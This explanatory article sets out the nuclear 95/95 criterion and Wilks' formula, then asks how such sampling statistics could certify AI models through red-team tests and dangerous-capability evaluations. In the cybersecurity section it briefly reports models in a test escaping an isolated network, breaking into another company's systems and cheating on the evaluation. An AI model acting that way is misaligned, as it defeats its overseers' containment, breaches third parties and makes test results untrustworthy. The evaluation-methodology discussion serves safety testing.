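# Why the nuclear 95/95 criterion transfers poorly to tests for dangerous AI capabilities

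## The nuclear 95/95 criterion and tests for dangerous AI capabilities

The 95/95 criterion, a standard of proof from nuclear engineering, requires analysts to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the outcomes they calculate for a reactor accident stay within a safety limit. US regulators accept it for accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water, and in its simplest form it takes only 59 runs of a computer simulation. AI developers face a problem that looks similar. They have to judge from a limited number of tests whether a system could help someone carry out, say, a complex cyberattack. A criterion with agreed percentages and a known sample size would be convenient for them. Whether it would mean the same thing depends on what the two 95s refer to, which is easiest to see in the reactor case.

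### The accident and its temperature limit

Most commercial reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel, which consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, and the fuel can overheat even after the reactor is shut down because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. Every such plant therefore has an emergency core cooling system, and its designers have to show that it would keep the fuel cool enough.

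The US rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, is usually cited by its number in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.46. It defines a loss-of-coolant accident as a hypothetical pipe break through which coolant escapes faster than the plant's normal make-up system can replace it. Analysts must consider breaks up to a complete severing of the biggest pipe, with water escaping from both ends. For all these breaks, the calculated peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the metal tubes reach, must not exceed 2200°F (1204°C). The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise (17% of its thickness at any point) and how much hydrogen the hot metal may generate, and it requires that the core keep a shape that water can cool, including over the long term. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the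 temperature and oxidation limits are meant to keep the cladding ductile. Brittle tubes could fail on a large scale, and water might then be unable to cool the displaced fuel rods.

Engineers don't test a working plant by severing its main pipe, so the evidence comes from computer codes that simulate the flow of water, steam and heat. Under the original 1974 rule, analysts had to feed these codes a prescribed set of pessimistic assumptions. Later research showed that the assumptions gave temperatures far above those expected in a real accident, and in 1988 the regulator allowed a second method, which engineers call best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis. Analysts may now use realistic models if they also estimate the uncertainty in the results and show "a high level of probability that the criteria would not be exceeded".

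The rule gives no number for "high" probability. NRC staff accept 95% in a regulatory guide, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), and the main reason they give is consistency with engineering practice in similar calculations. The guide does not also require 95% confidence. Analysts who can justify a bell-shaped distribution may add two standard deviations to their estimate, and the guide notes that this approach needs no confidence level. Confidence levels came in with methods based on random sampling. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* (2015), by Shockling, an engineer at the reactor maker Westinghouse, reports that "high probability" in the US had come to mean 95% probability with 95% confidence. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes a similar criterion in Germany, under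 which the cladding must stay at or below 1200°C with a probability of at least 95%.

The NRC is revising the American rule. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep the present criteria as one of two pathways and let plant owners choose a new performance-based pathway instead. The agency's chairman told reporters that he expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

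### Coverage and confidence

The simulation's uncertain inputs include the size of the break, the state of the plant when it happens, and physical constants that experiments have measured only roughly. If analysts could run the simulation as often as they liked, drawing these inputs at random each time, the calculated peak temperatures would form a distribution. The first 95 in the criterion refers to coverage, the share of that distribution that lies within the limit. The 95th percentile is the temperature that 95% of the results stay below, so 95% coverage requires the 95th percentile to lie below 2200°F.

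In practice the codes are slow, so analysts use a modest number of runs. A small sample can mislead because all the runs may turn out mild by chance. The second 95, confidence, accounts for this risk. It is the share of times the procedure would produce a true statement about coverage if analysts repeated it many times with fresh random samples.

Shockling demonstrated this by treating about 2,700 simulated results for large pipe breaks as the entire population, so that he knew the true 95th percentile, 1771°F. He then ran 10,000 mock analyses, in each of which he drew 59 results at random and used the highest as an upper estimate of the 95th percentile. The estimate was above 1771°F in about 95% of the analyses and below it in about 5%. An analyst who has only one sample of 59 cannot tell whether its estimate is too low. Most of the errors were on the cautious side, though, and the average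 estimate was 1921°F, 150 degrees too high.

### Why 59 runs are enough

The rule behind the number 59 goes back to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks, and the simplest case of Wilks' formula takes a few lines to derive.

A single random run lands below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95, because that is what the 95th percentile means. Two independent runs both land below it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and N independent runs all do so with probability 0.95^N. If all N runs lie below the percentile, then so does the largest of them. In every other case at least one run lies above it, and then the largest does too. So:

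probability that the largest of N runs exceeds the 95th percentile = 1 − 0.95^N

For 95% confidence this must be at least 0.95, which means that 0.95^N must be no more than 0.05. The equation balances at N = 58.4. With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, with 59 it is 95.2%, and 59 is therefore the smallest number that will do. (The Hungarian physicists Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, derive the same formula and round the answer to 58, but they add that engineers use 59.)

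Suppose the hottest of the 59 runs reaches 2000°F. The hottest run exceeds the 95th percentile at least 95% of the time. When it does, the percentile is below 2000°F and therefore below the 2200°F limit. This gives the 95/95 statement that, with at least 95% confidence, at least 95% of the distribution lies within the limit.

The derivation does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of uncertain inputs, so fifty-nine runs suffice whether there are three uncertain inputs or fifty. This largely explains why the method spread. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, in *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, attribute its popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation. The derivation does require the runs to be independent random draws from the distribution in question, and reactor analysts have to set up the calculation to ensure that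 they are.

Analysts can also use the second- or third-largest result instead of the largest. The second-largest of N runs exceeds the 95th percentile unless only one run or none lands above it, so its confidence is 1 − 0.95^N − N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1). This reaches 95% at N = 93, while the third-largest result requires 124 runs. An analysis can therefore pass with one run over the limit out of 93, or two out of 124. The extra runs also make the estimate steadier. In Shockling's mock analyses, the third-highest of 124 results was on average 90 degrees above the true percentile, compared with 150 for the highest of 59, and it varied much less between analyses. The share of analyses with an estimate below the true percentile stayed at the expected 5%, but the shortfalls were smaller.

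Bounding two outcomes together takes more runs than bounding one. In Shockling's mock analyses, the highest values from 59 runs bounded both the temperature and the oxidation of the cladding only 92% of the time. Wilks' formula for two outcomes requires 93 runs, again using the highest value of each.

Even a correct 95/95 statement does not bound the worst case. Pál and Makai showed this with a made-up distribution whose 95th percentile they knew to be 27.7. They drew one sample of 58 values, the largest of which was 45.0, and then a thousand more samples of the same size. The largest value exceeded the 95th percentile in 949 of the thousand samples, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But in 224 of them it also exceeded 45.0, the largest value in the first sample, and the highest value was 132.3. They concluded that a system can satisfy the criterion and still exceed its technological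 limit on rare occasions, and they advised stronger requirements, at greater expense.

### Testing an AI model for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it removes a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. How much of an obstacle it removes depends on who is using the model. Detailed laboratory advice may add little for a state weapons programme, and a novice who gets the same advice still lacks the materials. Evaluators therefore need a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. They also need a threshold that marks when the harm becomes feasible, and a comparison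 with what the same people could do without the model.

To test a model's cybersecurity capabilities, evaluators can give it a computer and a target in an isolated network and see how far it gets on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test had got out of the isolated network, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. In biology, researchers more often measure how much a model helps people, and whether the model appears dangerous can depend on which outcome they choose. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants did actual laboratory work, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people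 completed a multistage task.

The same model also gives different results with different prompts, tools, time limits and users. Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out what a model can do. It includes writing good prompts and connecting the model to software tools. Testers can also raise the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, or train the model further on relevant tasks. Elicitation effort is the money, computing, skill and time spent on this work.

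METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described an early way of organising this work in *Resources*, a draft guide from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4. METR assembled tasks that test a model's ability to work autonomously and rated their difficulty by how long a human expert would need, up to a week for the hardest. Testers following the guide examine the model's failures to separate real limits from spurious failures, which someone with a little more patience could easily fix. They correct for the spurious ones before scoring the model. METR hoped that a small, practised team could do this within a month. It also warned that testers could underestimate the model by mistaking a spurious failure for a real limit, or overestimate it by making the opposite mistake.

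A developer that says a model lacks a dangerous capability is claiming that no one described in the threat model, using the prompts, tools, computing and further training within their reach, could get the model past the stated threshold. This claim covers attempts that nobody has made yet, so it goes further than a report that the developer's testers failed. It concerns the best result that the people in the threat model could obtain, not the average one. It also concerns the model's ability rather than its willingness. A model that declines a request for attack code has shown only that it declines the request in that wording, and it may or may not be able to write the code. METR tried to separate ability from willingness by choosing tasks on which a model's performance would not depend much on its "disposition".

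### Fifty-nine prompts and no dangerous output

The arithmetic behind the 95/95 criterion works without temperatures. Pál and Makai describe a version, the sign test, in which analysts record only whether each run stayed within the limit and count the runs that did. If all of 100 runs stay within it, coverage is at least 97.0%, with 95% confidence. If 99 do, it is at least 95.3%. Any pass-or-fail test yields a count of this kind, including a prompt to an AI model if someone can grade the answer as dangerous or harmless.

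A tester could apply the criterion to an AI model in a simple way, by submitting 59 prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack, once each, and declaring the model "95/95 safe" if none produces dangerous output.

Suppose that conditions are ideal, so that the tester drew the 59 prompts independently and at random from a well-defined population and the grader would have recognised every dangerous answer. The failure rate is then the share of draws from this population, each put to the model once under the same conditions, that would produce a dangerous answer. If that rate were 5% or more, the chance of 59 clean answers in a row would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A tester who declares the rate to be below 5% only after 59 clean answers would therefore do so wrongly in fewer than one in twenty repetitions of the test.

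As with the reactor, the 95% confidence describes the procedure. Calculating the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 5% requires an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, Pál and Makai's formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.95^(N+1), or 95.4% for 59 clean answers. This is close to the 95% confidence level, but a different starting assumption could produce a larger gap.

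Under ideal random sampling, 59 clean results show with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate on that population of prompts is below 5%. They do not show that the rate is close to zero, because a model that gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred would still have a 55% chance of passing the test.

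## What makes a 95/95 statement valid in a reactor analysis

The test with 59 prompts gave a valid result only because the tester drew the prompts at random from a well-defined population and the grader recognised every dangerous answer. Reactor analysts need equivalent conditions. Running the simulation 59 times and taking the highest temperature is easy. Most of the effort goes into defining the population from which the runs are sampled and showing that the simulated reactor behaves like a real one.

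### From a named accident to 59 temperatures

The regulator, rather than the plant owner applying for a licence, decides which accidents to analyse and what counts as passing. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), who works at the Spanish nuclear regulator, describes this division of labour in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*. The regulator groups possible accidents into categories of similar frequency and represents each category by a few scenarios that are more severe than the rest. It also names the quantities to calculate and sets their limits. The plant owner chooses or develops the computer code, runs it and checks the results against the limits. The owner still has some discretion, and two teams that use the same method can get different results. Engineers call this the user effect and try to write methods that keep it small.

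With several limits, the regulator must also say whether the 95/95 criterion applies to each one separately or to all of them together. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the American rule left this unclear. He considers the joint requirement safer, because a design can meet each limit separately at the 95/95 level and still fail to meet them all together at that level. NRC staff let analysts analyze only the temperature limit if they can show that meeting it ensures that the other limits are met with at least the same probability.

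The code that calculates the temperature solves equations for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum in the cooling water. It also contains correlations, which are formulas with constants that come from experiments and that hold only for a limited range of conditions. The same inputs always produce the same temperature, so all the randomness in the analysis comes from the inputs. Mendizábal Sanz writes the relation between the code and the reactor as

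true value = M(X, C) + D(X)

where M is the code, X stands for the conditions in the plant, C for the code's adjustable constants, and D for the error that remains when all the inputs are right. Wilks' formula deals only with M. If D is large and makes the calculated temperatures too low, 59 runs will yield a confident statement about the wrong temperature, and so will 59,000.

Analysts then have to give each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, did this for a medium-sized pipe break in a generic 1,000-megawatt reactor. They listed 46 uncertain inputs, among them these:

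| Input | Range | Distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the break | 3 to 8 inches | uniform |
| Factor for the flow through the break | 0.75 to 1.25 | normal |
| Water temperature in the pipe leaving the reactor | 600.5 to 604.5 K | normal |
| Delay before emergency water injection starts | 15 to 27 seconds | beta |
| Delay before the main coolant pumps stop | 0 to 600 seconds | beta |

(A beta distribution is a curve that runs between two fixed end points and can lean to one side.) Yu and colleagues took their ranges and distributions from published studies, safety reports and experience with the model. They adapted some of them to their reactor and judged the result representative enough.

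This step leaves a lot of room for judgement. If the ranges are too narrow, the 59 temperatures will cluster too closely and the formula will still give 95/95. NRC staff therefore ask for a justification of each range and distribution. Mendizábal and Pelayo reviewed such analyses for the Spanish regulator. In *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the "Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty" Methodologies* (2008), they advise their colleagues to check above all that the analyst has not underestimated the uncertainty on the dangerous side. If a distribution is based on measurements, they want the analyst to shift it towards the dangerous values to allow for the small number of measurements. Where data are scarce, an expert may supply the distribution but has to justify it. If only the range of an input is known, the analyst can instead fix the input at a pessimistic value.

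A random number generator then picks a value for every input, and the code calculates one temperature from the complete set. Inputs may depend on each other within a run, in which case the analyst has to build the dependence into the draw, but the runs themselves must be independent. A code may well crash most often under extreme conditions, and leaving out those runs would then make the sample look milder than it should. Mendizábal and Pelayo expect analysts to retry a crashed run with a different time step or convergence setting. A run that still fails points to a shortcoming in the code, which analysts should report to its developers. They may replace the run with a fresh draw only if the experts believe that the code can simulate the accident despite the shortcoming.

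### Comparing the code with experiments

Experiments are the only direct evidence about D, the code's own error. NRC staff expect analysts to compare the code with two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests isolate one phenomenon, such as the behaviour of water that pumps inject above the core. Integral tests reproduce a whole accident in a model of the plant. For a large break, the most important comparison is between the measured and calculated peak cladding temperatures. Analysts also have to compare other quantities, because two errors in the code may cancel out in the temperature.

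Most of the test facilities are much smaller than a power reactor. A code that predicts their results well could still be wrong at full size, so the guide calls for comparisons with facilities of several sizes. If the code doesn't scale well, and especially if its predictions err on the dangerous side, the developers have to improve it before NRC staff will accept it for a full-size plant. Most integral tests also use electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel, so they can't be used to check how the code treats radioactive decay heat or the reaction between hot cladding and steam. Analysts have to estimate those uncertainties separately, as they must when they use a correlation outside the range of conditions the experiments covered.

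Mendizábal Sanz works out how to extend a statement about calculated temperatures to the real plant. Suppose analysts are 95% confident that the 95th percentile of the calculated temperatures is below the limit, and also 95% confident that the real temperature would be below that percentile. Each belief may be wrong up to 5% of the time, so both are right at least 90% of the time. The analysts can therefore be at least 90% confident that the real temperature would stay within the limit, which is a weaker guarantee than the criterion's 95%.

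The belief about the real temperature has to come from experiments, where engineers can measure it. Analysts can check how often the method calculates a higher temperature than the one measured, but they must then assume that it errs on the safe side at least as much for the full-size plant. Nobody can test this assumption without a real accident, but analysts can make it more plausible by adding pessimistic assumptions to the plant calculation that they leave out when they simulate the experiment. Mendizábal Sanz criticizes his own field because engineers routinely validate their codes but seldom validate the complete method, which also includes the assumptions and the treatment of uncertainty. Regulators also explicitly control the margin between the calculated temperature and the limit, but not the margin between the real temperature and the calculated one.

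### Searching for the worst break and sampling the rest

The size of the break is uncertain too, and an analyst could draw it at random along with everything else, as Yu and colleagues did. Mendizábal Sanz describes a different procedure as typical. It has two layers:

1. Analysts hold the inputs that have probability distributions at their normal or average values. They then search for the break size, the break location and the flow factor that produce the highest peak cladding temperature. They also look for the single failure of safety equipment that would raise the temperature most.
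2. They fix the break and the equipment failure at these worst values, draw the remaining inputs at random and apply Wilks' formula to the results.

The 95/95 statement covers only the inputs drawn at random. It means that at least 95% of the calculated outcomes stay within the limit, given the worst break and the worst equipment failure the analysts found. It does not account for how unlikely that combination may be.

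The law requires analysts to search for the worst break, and NRC staff describe how thorough the search should be. Analysts start with a complete break of the largest pipe and continue down to a size at which they can show that smaller breaks matter less. They include lengthwise splits in the largest pipes. The calculated breaks must be close enough together that the analysis would not miss unexpected behaviour between them. Analysts must also consider the loss of one piece of safety equipment, and cases in which only the plant's own power supply or only the outside grid is available. They may then estimate the uncertainty for the worst break alone, if they can show that this uncertainty is at least as large as for the other breaks.

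The worst case can be unexpected. In the simulations by Yu and colleagues, the smallest break in the range from 3 to 8 inches gave the highest temperatures. Mendizábal Sanz points out that a reactor's response can also be so irregular that setting every input to its individually worst value does not produce the worst result. The two-layer procedure could miss the worst combination for the same reason, since a break that is worst when all other inputs are average may not be worst when they are extreme.

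The result can depend on whether analysts fix a bad condition or average over it. Yu and colleagues compared several states of the emergency injection system, using a limit of 600°C because their code was too coarse to capture local hot spots. High-pressure pumps were available with a probability of 99.88%, and in those cases no run exceeded the limit. The probability that only low-pressure pumps were available was 0.12%. In that state, five of 59 runs exceeded the limit, so the analysis failed the 95/95 criterion. A separate set of 72 runs for the same state put the probability of staying within the limit at 83%. But when Yu and colleagues weighted each state by its likelihood, the overall probability of staying within the limit was 99.98%.

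Yu and colleagues prefer to report the weighted figure, along with the average margin and a separate search for the most severe case. They think this gives a more realistic picture and could reduce the regulatory burden on plant owners. But the weighted figure requires trustworthy probabilities for the states of the equipment, which an analyst who assumes the worst state does not need. Yu and colleagues took these probabilities from the plant's probabilistic risk model.

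### Why 5% is tolerable, and where the 95% came from

The probability in the criterion applies only once the accident has begun. Mendizábal and Pelayo define the safety margin as the probability that the calculated quantity stays below its limit, given that the accident occurs. Suppose a certain break had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A 5% chance of exceeding the limit after the break would then mean a one in 200,000 chance per year. The true figure would probably be lower, because the analysis assumes the worst size of break and an additional equipment failure. Exceeding the limit also may not cause damage, since the limit is a deliberately low estimate of the point at which damage starts. The same 5% would be far more worrying for something that happens every day, such as a request to a chatbot.

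The number is 95 largely because of precedent. NRC staff wanted to be consistent with earlier regulatory decisions about heat and coolant flow, in which they had already accepted 95% for other quantities. The most notable of these was a ratio that measures how close the fuel is to the point where a layer of steam insulates it from the water. The staff did not present 95% as the result of a calculation of acceptable risk. For small breaks, they considered the uncertainty of the accident calculation much less important than whether operators recognise the accident and whether the equipment works.

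The 95% confidence level has a different history. The first uncertainty methods of this type generally ignored the error from making a limited number of runs. The German company GRS then applied Wilks' formula to reactor codes with 95% confidence. According to Mendizábal Sanz, regulators began to ask explicitly for a particular combination of coverage and confidence only after the formula became popular. In 2026, Yu and colleagues still described 95/95 as the common choice.

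### Objections from within the field

Some nuclear physicists doubt that the highest result from 59 runs is a good basis for a decision. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, start from the principle that a repeated analysis should give roughly the same result. Two analyses with the same number of runs are interchangeable, so the second has an even chance of producing a higher maximum than the first. Pál and Makai repeated their experiment with the made-up distribution on 1,000 samples of 59 values, and the maxima ranged from 22 to 132. They warn that in half of all cases, a regulator who carries out an independent analysis may find a smaller safety margin than the plant owner did.

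Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, give an example in which the verdict would depend on which random sample was drawn. They drew four samples of 100 values from the same distribution, and the largest values were 33, 38, 36 and 53. If the limit were 40, the first three analyses would pass and the fourth would fail. They concluded that the method needs a larger safety margin. The fourth result would be a false alarm, though, because the true 95th percentile is well below 40.

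The reply to this objection is that the guarantee concerns the 95th percentile, not the maximum. In Pál and Makai's own results, about 940 of the 1,000 maxima were above the true 95th percentile, in line with the theory.

Pál and Makai prefer the sign test, which counts the runs that stay within the limit, so the analyst does not have to report a temperature that changes with every repetition. The result still depends on chance, because a repeated analysis may contain a different number of failures. The guarantee is also no stronger, because Mendizábal Sanz explains that Wilks' formula has an exact counterpart for counting failures.

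Their other test case, on rare failures, is a hypothetical device with 2,500 possible states, of which 25, or 1%, violate the safety limit. They ran 100 analyses, each on 59 randomly chosen states, and 55 of the analyses found no violation. (An AI model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred has the same chance of passing a test of 59 random prompts.) Pál and Makai say it is false to conclude from these 55 analyses that the device is safe. By the 95/95 criterion, however, that conclusion is correct, because 99% of the states are within the limit and the criterion requires only 95%.

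The example does show that 95% coverage can be too little. With 458 draws per analysis, which corresponds to 99% coverage with 99% confidence, only one of 100 analyses found no violation, but 73 still missed the single worst state. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find something rare, so analysts have good reason to search for the worst break instead of relying on random draws to include it.

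Other engineers complain that the method is too cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it at Idaho National Laboratory on a normal distribution, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 59 runs gave an estimate of 2.313, close to the 99th percentile. Using a lower-ranked result from a larger sample reduced the error, as it did in Shockling's mock analyses. The fourth-highest of 153 runs gave 1.989. Hallee and Metzroth recommended this version for future analyses with one of the laboratory's codes because it was more accurate and repeatable, and still needed far fewer runs than the 1,200 of an older method.

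A regulator may not mind the extra caution. Mendizábal Sanz calculates that the highest of 59 runs covers 98.3% of the distribution on average, compared with 97.6% for the third-highest of 124. The highest of 59 has a 45% chance of covering more than 99%, compared with 13% for the third-highest of 124. More runs bring the estimate closer to the 95th percentile, so a design that meets the criterion by a small margin is more likely to pass. The risk of wrongly accepting a design that just misses the criterion stays at about 5%.

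This holds only if analysts fix the number of runs and the rank in advance. Suppose an analyst plans 59 runs, sees one over the limit, and adds 34 more to reach 93, where Wilks' formula permits one over the limit. If exactly 5% of the distribution lies over the limit, the chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%, so the confidence level falls below 95%. Further rounds would lower it again.

### The conditions to look for in AI

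A 95/95 statement gives useful information about a real reactor only if the following conditions hold. Whether the criterion transfers to AI depends on how many of them have a counterpart there.

1. A regulator, and not the applicant, has named the accident, the quantities to calculate and their limits.
2. A physics code calculates these quantities, and experiments at several scales show how large its errors are and in which direction they go.
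3. Every sampled input has a range and a distribution that the analysts can justify.
4. Analysts have searched for the worst break and the worst equipment failure instead of leaving them to chance.
5. The runs are independent random draws, the analysts fixed their number in advance, and no failed run has quietly disappeared.
6. The accident is rare and the limit is cautious, so that society can tolerate the remaining 5%.

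## The case for certifying AI systems by sampling statistics

In one respect an AI tester has an easier job than a reactor analyst. The analyst samples from a computer simulation and then has to argue that the simulation resembles the reactor. The tester can prompt the actual model that the developer plans to release, thousands of times if necessary. If 59 simulated accidents can satisfy a nuclear regulator, several thousand answers from the real model should also count as evidence.

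Nobody appears to have proposed the 95/95 criterion for AI by name, but researchers have applied the same arithmetic to AI models. Kaur (2026) gives the fullest account, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures.) Kaur argues that safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, support some claims and not others, and that a developer can calculate which ones before running the test. Kaur therefore rejects the view that these benchmarks are close to worthless.

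### What a clean result rules out

Under the same ideal conditions as the 59-prompt test, a model with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of giving n harmless answers in a row. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. A model with a failure rate of 1% would have a 0.5% chance of a clean result. At a rate of 0.1% the chance is 59.4%, so a clean result is weak evidence against a rate that high.

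A tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% when the failure rate is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. These numbers come from Wilks' formula. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% replaces 0.95 with 0.99 in the formula, so the confidence after N clean prompts is 1 − 0.99^N, which is just below 95% for 298 prompts and 95.05% for 299.

| Failure rate to rule out | Coverage in Wilks' formula | Clean prompts needed for 95% confidence | Chance of a clean result from 520 prompts at this rate |
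| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | practically zero |
| 1% | 99% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 29,956 | 94.9% |

The formula also works for graded scores, such as ratings of how harmful each answer is. The highest score is then the upper estimate, like the highest cladding temperature in a reactor analysis. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026) call such an estimate an upper tolerance bound in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*.

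A tester who has already run the benchmark can use the calculation in reverse to find an upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − p)^520 = 0.05 gives p = 0.57%, so a tester who sees no failures in 520 prompts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 174. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this bound, known in medical statistics as the rule of three. Kaur points out that developers could report such bounds without further testing, since they already have the data.

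Certifiers would have to choose the right formula, however. The usual error bar for a proportion has zero width when a test finds no failures, as if the failure rate were exactly zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and they recommend other intervals for small tests. When a test finds no failures, the lower end of the interval is zero under the standard exact method, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the data remain compatible with a model that never fails.

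Of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. Those seven are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% but too small to rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models takes far more data. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 1%.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

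A regulator may also want to know how much more likely a clean result makes it that the model is safe. Kaur answers by comparing two hypotheses, for example failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A run of 520 clean answers is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the 1% rate should fall by that factor. Someone who considered both rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the 1% rate a probability of about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%.

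How much 520 clean answers shift the odds depends heavily on which failure rates are being compared. Relative to a model that never fails, they reduce the odds of a 1% failure rate by a factor of 186, but the odds of a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.7.

How far the odds that a model is unsafe should fall before its release depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at the outset, and releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The odds then have to fall a hundredfold. If the hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. It takes 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower, and 92,097 if they are a hundred times lower.

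Kaur uses the term evidential ceiling for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the higher of the two failure rates being compared is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures this rare, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. A more sensitive grader may help because it counts borderline answers as failures, which raises the failure rate the test has to detect.

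Kaur also finds that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result from 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also points to the lower rate, though less strongly. However, a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which a clean result cannot rule out because another method might have elicited it.

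Bayesian methods can assign a probability to every possible failure rate, not only to two hypotheses. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the simplest version, which treats all rates as equally likely before the test. The result is close to the confidence bound, as it was with the 59 prompts. After 520 clean answers, the probability is 95% that the rate is below 0.57%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that repeats the calculation for a family of starting assumptions and reports the range of results, so that the conclusion depends less on any one assumption.

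Bayesian methods also let testers use earlier results to decide what to test next. A reactor analyst who adds runs after seeing the results can no longer claim the same statistical confidence, but a Bayesian probability stays valid as long as the starting assumption is sound. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how often repeated attempts at each prompt would produce a given behaviour. After every answer, they choose the prompt that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer answers than spreading the attempts evenly. On 100 harmful requests to an OpenAI model, it gave little advantage because the model treated nearly all of them alike. These probabilities describe a fixed set of prompts, so a tester still needs a random sample or some other link to draw conclusions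 about requests outside it.

### What counts as one trial

All these calculations assume independent trials, and testers can easily overestimate how many they have. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur adjusts for this with a correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

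Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 illustrates a related difficulty. Its testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts for which the model gave a harmful answer. From these counts, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of harmful answers would better describe what users receive, but nobody can calculate it because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

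The number of independent trials changes most when testers adapt. If an expert studies each refusal before writing the next attack, a hundred attacks are not a hundred independent draws, because each depends on the ones before. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. Another trial must start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no information carried over. A 95/95 statement about expert attacks would then require 59 separate campaigns without a success.

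A single campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations and did not measure them. Testers therefore need to know how often a campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

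### Testing the procedure on a capable model

When a test campaign fails to find a capability, either the model lacks it or the testers were not good enough to find it. To tell these apart, Kaur asks testers to run the same procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, and measure how often they succeed. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Without that rate, readers cannot judge how strongly a failure to find the capability suggests that the model lacks it.

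This is probably the best argument for applying sampling statistics to dangerous capabilities. If a campaign finds the capability in the control 90% of the time, and would do equally well on a new model that had it, two independent campaigns would both miss it only 1% of the time. If both found nothing, the developer would have much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than the mere fact that its testers had failed to find it.

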